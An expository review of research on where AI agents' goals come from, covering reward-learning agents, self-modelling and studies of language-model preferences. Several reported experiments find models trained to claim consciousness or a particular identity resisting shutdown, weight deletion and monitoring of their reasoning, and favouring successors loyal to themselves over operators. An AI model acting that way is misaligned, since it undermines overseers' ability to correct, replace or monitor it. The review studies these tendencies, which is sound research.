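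Another error comes from hidden information. Suppose an expert trader buys when private information says a share will rise and sells when it says the share will fall. A predictor trained only on the trades will associate both buying and selling with profit. It picks one at random and predicts a profit, as if its own choice were evidence that it had the expert's information. Retraining on the results of its own trades would correct this.

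Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, compared decision transformers with a simpler method. They kept only the most successful 10% of records and trained a smaller network to imitate them, without giving it any returns. The smaller network did better than the decision transformer on seven of nine simulated walking and running datasets in which reward came only at the end. In such tasks, the target return may do little more than select which records to imitate. Decision transformers also struggle with trajectory stitching, which means combining the good start of one attempt with the good finish of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this difficulty their central limitation.

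### Rewards without a task

A crawling baby explores a room although nobody has given it a task. Researchers imitate this with *intrinsic motivation*, a reward that depends on the agent's own predictions or knowledge. A simple version rewards prediction errors, so the agent seeks out things it can't predict. Such an agent may stay forever in front of a television showing random noise, because it can never learn to predict the picture.

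Hadi's account of a seminar, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, describes Keller's simulated zebrafish, which uses a more elaborate reward. In the experiment on real fish, researchers hold a young zebrafish's head still and show it a moving floor. If they disconnect the display from its tail movements, swimming no longer changes what the fish sees. The fish struggles, gives up for a while, and then tries again.

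Keller first let the simulated fish swim freely and learn a model of how its surroundings normally respond to it. In the experiment, the fish kept this model fixed while learning another for the new conditions. Its reward was the distance between the current mismatch between new and normal conditions and the recent average mismatch, whether above or below. If the mismatch had averaged 0.5, a value of either 0.9 or 0.1 would give a reward of 0.4. The fish could therefore gain reward both by entering unfamiliar conditions and by leaving them.

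The simulated fish alternated between effort and rest like the real fish. Agents with other standard intrinsic rewards settled into a single pattern, such as swimming at full power or not at all. The simulated fish's internal activity also matched recordings of real brains about as well as one fish's brain matches another's, although Keller did not train the agent on any brain data. The match in behaviour is important evidence because the brain activity in this experiment is quite simple. Even an agent rewarded only for prediction errors, which behaved nothing like a fish, accounted for about 60% of the variation in neural activity.

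The fish learned when to swim or rest, along with its model of normal conditions. But Keller wrote the formula for the reward, and training adjusted the fish to obtain more reward. The example shows that an agent can behave purposefully without an external task, but not that it can do so without a pre-set objective in training.

The reward function itself changes in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2024). Simulated creatures called Ents eat, exchange goods, breed and die. Each inherits from its mother a set of numbers for how rewarding different things are, and expectations about how much reward they will bring. Ents that become mothers pass on both, updated from their own experience. Bailey did not reward survival, but populations that behaved badly enough would die out.

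The Ents gave up a harmful behaviour that their original rewards had encouraged, did more of a beneficial one, and responded appropriately to new objects. Bailey chose the initial components of the reward and the rule for changing them, but not the values they reached. An Ent's reward function is explicit and partly inherited, so the population does not need one permanent objective, though it does need a starting point and a world in which some rewards lead to extinction.

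### Predicting and detecting oneself

Some agents rely on a self-model to decide what to do. AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could run in full, considers every computable environment that might explain its experience. It then searches through its possible future actions for those with the highest expected reward. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace the search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has hypotheses about its own policy as well as about the environment, and revises them as it observes its actions. It values a possible action a as

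value(a) = Σ w(π) × w(ν) × Q(a, π, ν)

Here w(π) and w(ν) are the probabilities Self-AIXI assigns to each policy π and environment ν, and Q is the reward it would expect in that environment if it took action a and then followed that policy. It takes the action with the highest value. Each action becomes new evidence about its policy, so it gradually learns to predict its own improvements.

In the card game, an agent that expects to play at random after its first card values a diamond at 1/4 and a heart at 1/2, so it plays the heart. After a diamond it would actually have played two more, but it may never discover this. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, assuming that its actual policy is among its hypotheses. They also assume that its shortfall on paths it avoids is not much larger than on the path it takes, which rules out the card game case.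 They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this second condition except in exotic circumstances. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Self-prediction therefore replaces much of the planning in Self-AIXI, but the agent's goal still comes from the reward. Self-AIXI uses beliefs about itself only to estimate how much reward each option would bring, whereas in Ngo's account such beliefs cause actions.

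Robots can also learn models of their own bodies. By moving its arm, a robot can learn how its joint commands affect the position of its hand, and which part of a camera image shows the hand. Rolf and Asada (2014) point out in *Where do goals come from?* that designers still generally handcraft the goals of such robots. For example, a robot may learn how to put its hand on a cup because a designer gave it that goal.

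Rolf and Asada propose that a robot could derive its goals from rewards. They rewrite the reward as

reward = −(goal − effect)² + other terms

The robot infers the goal from its situation and detects the effect of its own action. In the reaching example, the goal is the cup's position and the effect is the hand's position. The robot has to learn to do both together, because it cannot tell whether it has achieved a goal without detecting what it has done. In one experiment, the reward depended only on how visually striking the scene was. The system learned to treat objects as goals and to detect its own hand, and it used both abilities to learn to reach.

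Rolf and Asada prove that any reward function can take this form, but the result may not look much like a goal. Suppose the reward is 2ca, where c describes the situation and a is the size of the action. This equals −(c − a)² + c² + a². If c is positive, a larger action always earns more reward, so the agent should choose the largest one available, even though the first term suggests that its goal is to make a equal to c. As with Shah's twitching robot, a description that fits every case does not by itself reveal a goal. The description reveals one here only when the other terms have little effect on the choice. Even then, they treat the goal as a summary of the reward, which has to exist first.

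### World-models for given goals

Some researchers have argued that capable agents can do without a world-model and simply react to what they perceive. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is impossible for agents that are good at a wide enough range of goals. Their agent receives a goal, which may combine up to n steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who knows its policy can then work out the probability P that an action will have a given result, with an error of at most

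√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a door opens half the time when a robot pushes it. An observer can estimate this probability by giving the robot goals that it can achieve in either of two ways and seeing which way it attempts. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11 when the robot can handle goals of 51 steps, and by at most about 0.03 when it can handle 501. This reverses the Dana example, where we knew the probabilities and inferred her utility for Leeds.

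The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that the agent can fully observe it, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also excludes agents that pursue only immediate results, because their policies may contain no information about these probabilities. It does not require the agent to satisfy the axioms of rational preference.

The theorem supports the claim that capable agents predict the world, but it cannot show where goals come from, because the goals are inputs to the agent. It also does not establish that the agent has a self-model, because the probabilities describe what follows an action, not which action the agent will take. An observer can recover the world-model from the policy even if the agent never consults that model, much as an observer can construct an as-if utility function.

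In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) start from an agent's goal and derive how the agent represents the world. For example, someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route as equivalent. If they also want coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. On this account, an agent's categories and values develop together from its goal, but the goal itself, a preference between kinds of experience, is taken as given.

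### What a working system can prove

The CoinRun agent is a good candidate for a counterexample to the claim that every goal-directed agent must consult a utility function. It acted in a goal-directed way, getting past obstacles to reach the end of the level. Its training produced a *critic*, which estimates future reward, but a separate *actor* chose the moves, and the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin. Nobody fully understands the actor's weights, so we can't rule out that it contains something like a utility function. But nobody wrote one into it, and it did not pursue the reward its designers specified.

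Every trained network has a pre-set objective for its training process, the *loss function*, which measures its errors. But the loss makes a poor utility function for the agent. A decision transformer's loss measures the difference between its predicted actions and the recorded ones. The same trained network can receive a target of 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the loss does not determine which outcome it will pursue.

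The defender is right that designers supplied some standard in all of these systems, whether as rewards, labels on past attempts, a choice of successful examples or a formula for curiosity. The systems therefore don't show that prediction alone can produce goals. The lack of an example doesn't show that it can't, because engineers usually build agents for particular tasks and have little reason to leave the standard out.

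The standard can, however, come from the choice of training data instead of the loss function. Douglas and colleagues' method keeps only the winning card games, so the predictor learns to win. If a designer kept only the losing games, the same loss function would produce a predictor that reliably lost.

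## Experiments that change what a language model says about itself

If an agent's goals depend on what kind of agent it takes itself to be, changing its picture of itself should change its goals. Psychologists have tested this on people with mild interventions, such as telling children that they are tidy. Language models allow a stronger test, because researchers can train a model on almost any description of itself and compare the trained model with the original.

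### Claiming to be conscious

OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) *fine-tuned* it, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These 600 short questions and answers taught it to say that it was conscious and had feelings, while still calling itself an AI. The researchers then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples did not mention, using single questions and longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

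The fine-tuned model's answers changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its reasoning. They sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, and they objected more to developers deleting its weights or changing its *persona*, the character it acts as. They also requested more independence and expressed dislike of people monitoring the reasoning it writes out before answering. Chua and colleagues saw no clear change in its answers about red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or about wanting a physical body.

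Training a model to make any strange claim about itself might have had similar effects. To check, the researchers trained another copy to say it was running on a toaster, and Chua reports no significant differences between that copy and the original. They also trained one copy to say it was not conscious, in the same short format, and another to say it was a conscious human. The "human" copy behaved somewhat differently from the "conscious AI" copy.

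A commenter suspected that the effect arose because the training answers did not sound like GPT-4.1. A rerun with answers the model had written itself produced a stronger effect, but these answers were also longer and focused more on consciousness.

Fine-tuning shifted the open models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same directions, but less. In the longer conversations, DeepSeek's attitude to most kinds of safety research hardly changed. The same commenter doubted the paper's error bars, which were based on only six observations and left out the randomness of the automated conversations. The direction of the main shifts therefore seems more certain than their size.

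### New goals or old ones

Another commenter argued that GPT-4.1 already had opinions about how people should treat a conscious AI, and that the training merely taught it that it was one. To test this, they asked the original model to imagine a new AI that was certainly conscious and to rate various ways of treating it from −5 to +5. GPT-4.1 gave −4 to permanently deleting the AI's weights, −2 to monitoring its reasoning, 0 to red-teaming it and +4 to giving it more autonomy.

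These ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with Chua and colleagues' results, so they account for about 59% of the variation. The figure is rough because it comes from one answer to one prompt. Chua replied that it would be interesting to find out when such predictions fail. One failed for embodiment, which GPT-4.1 rated at +2 although the fine-tuned model showed no clear wish for a physical body.

A maximiser would behave in much the same way as the model in the commenter's result. Suppose an agent has a fixed utility function that gives −4 to the deletion of a conscious AI and 0 to the deletion of any other. If the agent thinks it is 1% likely to be conscious, its own deletion has an expected utility of −0.04. If someone convinces it that the probability is 90%, the expected utility falls to −3.6. The agent now has a much stronger reason to resist deletion, although only its beliefs have changed.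 The experiment therefore shows that a model's self-description affects what it says it wants, but doesn't show that those wants came from the self-description.

These attitudes may have come from human writing, in which conscious beings usually value their survival and privacy. Chua and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned model always identified itself as an AI. However, a model that calls itself an AI could still pick up human attitudes along with the word "conscious". *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in three small models. The researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes claiming consciousness from denying it, and strengthened that pattern while the models answered surveys.

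The models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 7.04 out of 10. Their answers to 95 questions about subjects such as religion, values and hope also moved closer to those of people. On a scale from −1 to 1, their belief in life after death rose from −0.73 to 0.53, against a human average of 0.61. A conscious AI has no special reason to believe in an afterlife, so the models' higher ratings of their own minds seem to be associated with a broad range of human attitudes.

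Besides changing how the models described themselves, the intervention raised their ratings of how much mind technological devices have from 1.88 to 6.82. People rated such devices 1.86 on average. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the models' claims about their own consciousness caused the other changes.

### Changing what "I" refers to

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, taught five open models that "I" refers to one of five things: the model's weights, the process currently running, the whole family of related models, its objective, or its preferences. They taught each description with 1,200 short dialogues, which explained what would count as the same self and when that self would end. The experiment avoided the word "conscious", and Hao and Ho filtered out anything that expressed a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness.

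They then asked each model to approve or reject proposals. One set of proposals would end one of the five things and leave the others alone. Another set would shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to another system, either identical to it or unrelated. A third set would copy the model for no practical purpose. The first column of figures below shows, in percentage points, how much more often models rejected proposals to end whatever they had learned to identify with.

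| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejections | Accepts identical replacement | Accepts unrelated replacement | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Running process | 52 | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Model family | 27 | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Objective | 8 | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 24 | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Original models | – | 47% | 58% | 15% |

The training changed what the models resisted more than it increased their resistance. It affected how often models rejected the end of something they did not identify with, and 14 of the 20 changes were decreases. A model that identified with its weights usually refused to let the operator delete them, but usually agreed to let its running process end when an identical system would keep the same weights. A model that identified with its running process objected in both cases, since that process would end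 either way.

Hao and Ho also asked the models how to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of the original models' answers, the successor would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, objective or preferences made the successor their own continuation in 43% to 48% of answers.

All of these were hypothetical, forced choices, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The comparison with the original models is also weak in places. The original gpt-oss-120b declined most such questions, and only 9 of its 64 responses about replacing its weights contained a decision.

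The effect is still impressively specific, which associations with the word "conscious" cannot explain. However, the training text specified when the models would end but gave them no reason to mind. The models must already have had an aversion to ending, perhaps learned from human writing. This resembles Velleman's theory, in which a person's self-image directs a motive that it did not create. It also fits a maximiser with a constant preference for survival and a new belief about what counts as surviving.

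### Reading about other AIs

Fine-tuning happens after a model has formed most of its picture of the world. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier, during *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the text contained about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

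The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. One action was *misaligned*, meaning that it served the AI's own power, survival or goals against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary text reduced it to 31%.

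The synthetic documents described situations like those in the questions, so the models might have learned only how to answer those questions. Tice and colleagues therefore held back 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, that had no matching documents. On these, the good examples reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples left the rate at 40%. All the models then received the same further training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

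Imitation is the simplest explanation. A model has read about what AI systems do, and when someone tells it that it is one, it continues the text to match what it has read. We would expect this if the self-prediction view is right, because on that view a model's expectation about how an AI behaves becomes its own behaviour, and it needs no prior desire to behave well or badly.

The evidence for harmful imitation is much weaker than the evidence for helpful imitation. A model picking answers at random would score 50%, so neither 45% nor 51% shows a tendency to misbehave. The bad examples did not affect answers to the held-out questions either. After the further training, the model that had been trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

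The good examples may have taught the model more than what AIs are like. Each document explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so the model could have learned reasons for acting well that apply to anyone. Training the model on documents about people who behave well in the same situations would help to separate the two explanations. If those documents worked equally well, the model's picture of AI would matter less than the results suggest.

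### Playing a part

Chua and colleagues also told the original GPT-4.1, in its standing instructions, to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but much further. Since this model was playing a part as instructed, the fine-tuned one may have learned to play the same part without the instruction. A commenter similarly objected that saying "I am conscious" activates a ready-made character from the training data, who naturally talks about autonomy and survival.

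One study counts against the idea that models claim consciousness only as a performance. Live Science's *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim it's conscious* reports that researchers prompted models to think about their own thinking, and that the models claimed awareness more often when their ability to role-play or deceive was suppressed. Futurism's *I'm Sorry, Dave* adds that strengthening deception made these claims rarer. The researchers still listed sophisticated simulation and mimicry of training data as possible explanations. The result also concerns claims about experience, not preferences about shutdown.

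Role-play does not clearly conflict with the self-modelling view. Velleman's version of the robot Gilbert narrates a character and then acts to match the narration, which is much like playing a part. The objection that a model is only role-playing has force if the model can easily drop the part, or if the part changes only what the model says.

There is only modest evidence so far that changing what a model says about itself also changes how it acts. In one of Chua and colleagues' tasks, a simulated user asked the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to contribute to a proposal for analysing the reasoning of AI systems, and the model sometimes inserted clauses that limited surveillance of that reasoning. It did so openly, and only because the user had asked for its contribution. It remained helpful even on tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it sabotage one. Its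 preferences may therefore have been weak, or outweighed by its earlier training to be helpful, or present only in what it said.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, studied how far a new self-description spreads into ordinary work. They rewarded five small models for answering questions about themselves in a human-like way, and trained matching copies with the rewards reversed. One human-like model said it felt anxious about its existence ending, while its counterpart said it had no self to worry about. Because the training covered self-preservation directly, the experiment cannot show whether a wish to preserve oneself emerges from a self-image.

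Most differences on standard benchmarks were small. The human-like versions of all five models scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower on a test of truthfulness. They were 0.2 to 1.6 points more accurate on a test in which users sometimes pushed a wrong opinion, though the smallest gain was within the variation between training runs. A model can apparently change a great deal in how it talks about itself and still do other tasks much as before.

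### Predicting their own behaviour

If a model's self-description guides its behaviour, the model should be able to predict what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine evaluations and models from six companies. In one evaluation, a user disputed the model's correct answers, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave in for each academic subject. They also asked the model to predict these rates, and correlated its predictions with its behaviour.

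When models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour was 0.04, which is almost useless. It rose to 0.24 when they could see the exact questions. But asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28), and averaging other models' predictions about themselves worked better (0.35). Large, recent models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than small ones. The one reliable effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below those of a generic AI.

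Some earlier results are more favourable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same behaviour. Lindsey concludes that models have privileged access to what they have learned, though not necessarily awareness of their own processing. In another study Lindsey describes, models predicted their own outputs fairly well, but did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. Tests of this kind mostly concern single responses. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), for example, models predict the first few words of an answer, or the conclusion they would reach after reasoning through a moral dilemma. A model might do this well and still be unable to predict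 how often it gives in to pressure.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. This is the fixed-point problem from FixDT, in which a credence can stop being accurate as soon as the agent adopts it. Researchers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but the predictions might never match the behaviour.

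A defender of the self-prediction view can reply that the relevant predictions are the model's probabilities for its next word, which come true because the software uses them to pick that word. But this is true of every language model, whatever it says about itself, so it gives no reason to expect that training a model to call itself conscious would change its other preferences, which is what the defender wants to explain.

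The results suggest instead that a model describing itself is mostly describing AI assistants in general. Such a description could still guide behaviour, as *Alignment Pretraining* suggests, but it could not explain why models differ. In tests of whether AI agents follow set policies, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The models cannot report what produces those differences.

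### Testing whether a self-description does any work

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose a stricter standard. A self-description counts as part of a self only if changing it systematically changes the agent's later planning, use of memory or evaluation of outcomes. Changes in style or a general loss of ability do not qualify. In their example, if an agent says it likes chocolate but later passes it over when choosing among several foods, its statement was only a report.

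Researchers could apply this standard to agents that keep memories between sessions. They could delete one memory, or edit one entry in the agent's description of itself, and see whether only the decisions that depend on it change. Editing the self-description should affect which tasks the agent accepts, as well as what it says about itself when asked. Researchers could also remove a commitment the agent made earlier, to test whether the agent had been keeping it to its own disadvantage and without a current instruction to do so.

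Yoshizawa and Kanai's most specific test changes only who made a commitment. Suppose an agent remembers promising a colleague to check a set of records every week, and the checks slow down its other work. The researchers would rewrite the memory so that a different agent made the promise. An agent whose only goal is accurate records should keep checking, but one that checks because it made the promise should check less or stop. The researchers would also vary the names and pronouns, in case the agent is only reacting to the word "I".

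They expect many existing agents with memory to pass the basic versions of these tests. Passing would show that self-descriptions can affect action, which Hao and Ho's forced choices do not establish. But a maximiser could pass some of the tests too. For example, a maximiser that comes to believe it is bad at arithmetic will start using a calculator, because the new belief changes the best way to achieve its old goal.

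To find out whether a self-description gives an agent goals, researchers would first need to know what the agent already values. They could extend the commenter's experiment by asking the original model, many times and in many ways, how it would treat various kinds of agents and what such agents should do. They could then use the answers to predict how the model's choices would change if it came to believe it was one of them. If fine-tuning also produced changes they had not predicted in choices where the model has to give something up, and a control like the toaster model showed no such changes, a new belief combined with old values would not be enough to explain the result.

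## Whether language models have stable preferences

Asking a language model what it values is useful only if its answers are reasonably stable. The maximiser view suggests that preferences should become more consistent as models become more capable, and that a model's preferences should be much the same across tasks. The evidence supports the first prediction better than the second.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

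Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs were drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and the models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders.

Because the answers sometimes varied, they fitted a *random-utility model*, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

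P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at 0, about 0.84 at 1 and about 0.98 at 2. Suppose three outcomes have means of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, and each has a variance of 0.18, so the square root of the sum of any two variances is 0.6. The language model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. The fit is informative if it correctly predicts comparisons that the researchers did not use to estimate the means and variances.

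These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Preference cycles, like those of Omohundro's traveller, were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average over the possible candidates. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework requires averages of this kind.

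Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Another explanation for the trend is that larger models know more. A model that knows the populations of cities will rank them consistently without wanting any city to be large. A model that has learned which outcomes people usually consider better could likewise rank those outcomes consistently without wanting any of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data causes this. Their finding fits this explanation, though people also learn many of their values from others.

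### Letting the model decline to choose

The most widely discussed result concerned human lives. For outcomes of the form "N people in country X are saved", Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. If two countries have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, the rate is ten to one, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The rate depends heavily on small differences in utility. If the two values of b differed by half as much, it would be about three to one.

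Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the result depended on forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" as the midpoint, and it chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny such preferences if asked outright, so they could argue that the forced choices reveal a bias the model would not otherwise show. A person can sincerely believe that all lives are equal and still be biased when forced to choose. But most decisions about aid allow an equal split, and the forced choices don't show that GPT-4o would reject one.

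Forced choices also conceal gaps in preferences. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the first option as the model's way of expressing indifference, and their fits improve when they treat it that way. They could distinguish indifference from one of Thornley's preferential gaps by raising the $3,000 by a dollar or so, since an indifferent model would then prefer the money.

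The format of a survey affects models' answers too. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions, and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they fitted to models were stable when they changed the language, punctuation or labels of their questions. Averaging over both orders of the possible answers removes some of the effects that Khan and colleagues measured, so a fitted utility can be more stable than any one answer.

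### The same options in another setting

"200 of the 600 people will live" and "400 of the 600 people will die" describe the same result, so an agent that cares only about results should treat them alike. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models chose a safe option over a risky one when the options were worded as gains or as losses. With no additional information available, all six models chose the safe option much less often under the loss wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

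Access to four cards of information reduced the gap from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 and from 69 to 10 for Qwen3 235B. For the small model GPT-4o-mini, the gap rose slightly, from 60 to 66. Some models may therefore rely on the wording mainly when they have little other information.

The task a language model is working on can affect its choices even when the question stays the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Across more than 1.2 million decisions, the task affected choices far more than rephrasing the question did. In a set of 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but rankings within the more subjective categories changed considerably. The median shift in exchange rates between outcomes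 was a factor of 2.47.

A separate test examined how the five models rank countries on traits such as culture and democracy. The rankings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed the most between tasks. They differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between tasks, compared with 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B. This counts against the idea that greater capability makes preferences more stable across settings, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

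A defender of the maximiser view can reply that a speechwriter expresses different opinions for different clients without changing their own preferences. The video script required the model to speak as the user, so its choices there may have been guesses about the user's taste. This reply seems right for some of the shifts. It also means that an observer can't simply take a model's choices as evidence of its own preferences, since people mostly use these models to make choices on someone else's behalf.

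Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) avoided this problem in *Incoherent Values?* by keeping the setting fixed and changing the outcomes. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each. Suppose a model would rather protect a forest than fund a museum, and would rather protect the forest and its river than the forest alone. It should then prefer protecting the forest and river to funding the museum. If it chooses the museum, its preferences form a cycle.

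The researchers had the models compare seven versions of each outcome with 30 other statements. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these series of comparisons showed a preference for the outcome that never dropped as the outcome improved. The highest score was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they understood which was better.

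A single small dip makes a series fail the test, but a model that always chooses the museum over the outcome passes, because its series is flat. Opus 4.6 responded unusually little to the improvements, so its high score may partly reflect flat series. Overall, 77% of series had a statistically significant upward trend, which suggests that most models respond to the improvements but combine them inconsistently with other considerations.

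Larger models were not reliably better. With reasoning turned off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Turning reasoning on raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%, but it made another model, GLM-4.5, less consistent.

Models may be inconsistent in this way because they have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict models' choices better than one does. The company board in Bales's example shows how this could produce cycles. If a model answers each question by picking one of the three directors' rankings at random, it will choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. Each ranking is consistent, but no random-utility model of the kind Mazeika and colleagues used can fit these choices, because it would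 have to give X a higher mean utility than Y, Y a higher mean than Z, and Z a higher mean than X.

### Choices that cost something

A model can state a preference without having to act on it, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. Models were more likely to choose the shorter of two versions of a task when the task was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. These preferences don't obviously serve the developers, who want to sell systems that do tedious work and answer honestly.

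More capable models again had fewer preference cycles. When models chose between questions to answer, the correlation between capability and cycle frequency was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured the first or second option. When models chose between professional tasks, such as work in real estate or manufacturing, leaving out those models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Capable models may therefore look more coherent when choosing between professional tasks partly because they are less prone to picking an option by its position. The most capable models in the study were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors.

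Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they did. They first asked the models what they would most like to talk about, then let them move between four virtual rooms containing letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. In some sessions, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism cost 2. In others, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the room with criticism earned 20.

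The models' choices of room correlated reliably with their stated preferences, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. Their answers to a questionnaire about their own wellbeing were much less stable, and generally shifted when the researchers changed the prompt without changing its meaning. A model can thus have fairly stable preferences for some topics even if it doesn't describe its own wellbeing consistently.

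The most direct way to test whether fitted utilities motivate a model is to offer it something it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which were essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

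The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when told how important it was to perform well, they wrote entries that won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that instruction.

The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save anyone's life. But when the prize would fund something harmful, their entries got worse and won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated prize, so the models did not simply ignore what would happen if they won. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which could explain the decline even if the models did not weigh outcomes. The fitted utilities described how the models compared outcomes, but an agent that maximised those utilities and believed the offer would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked higher.

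### Long tasks and random errors

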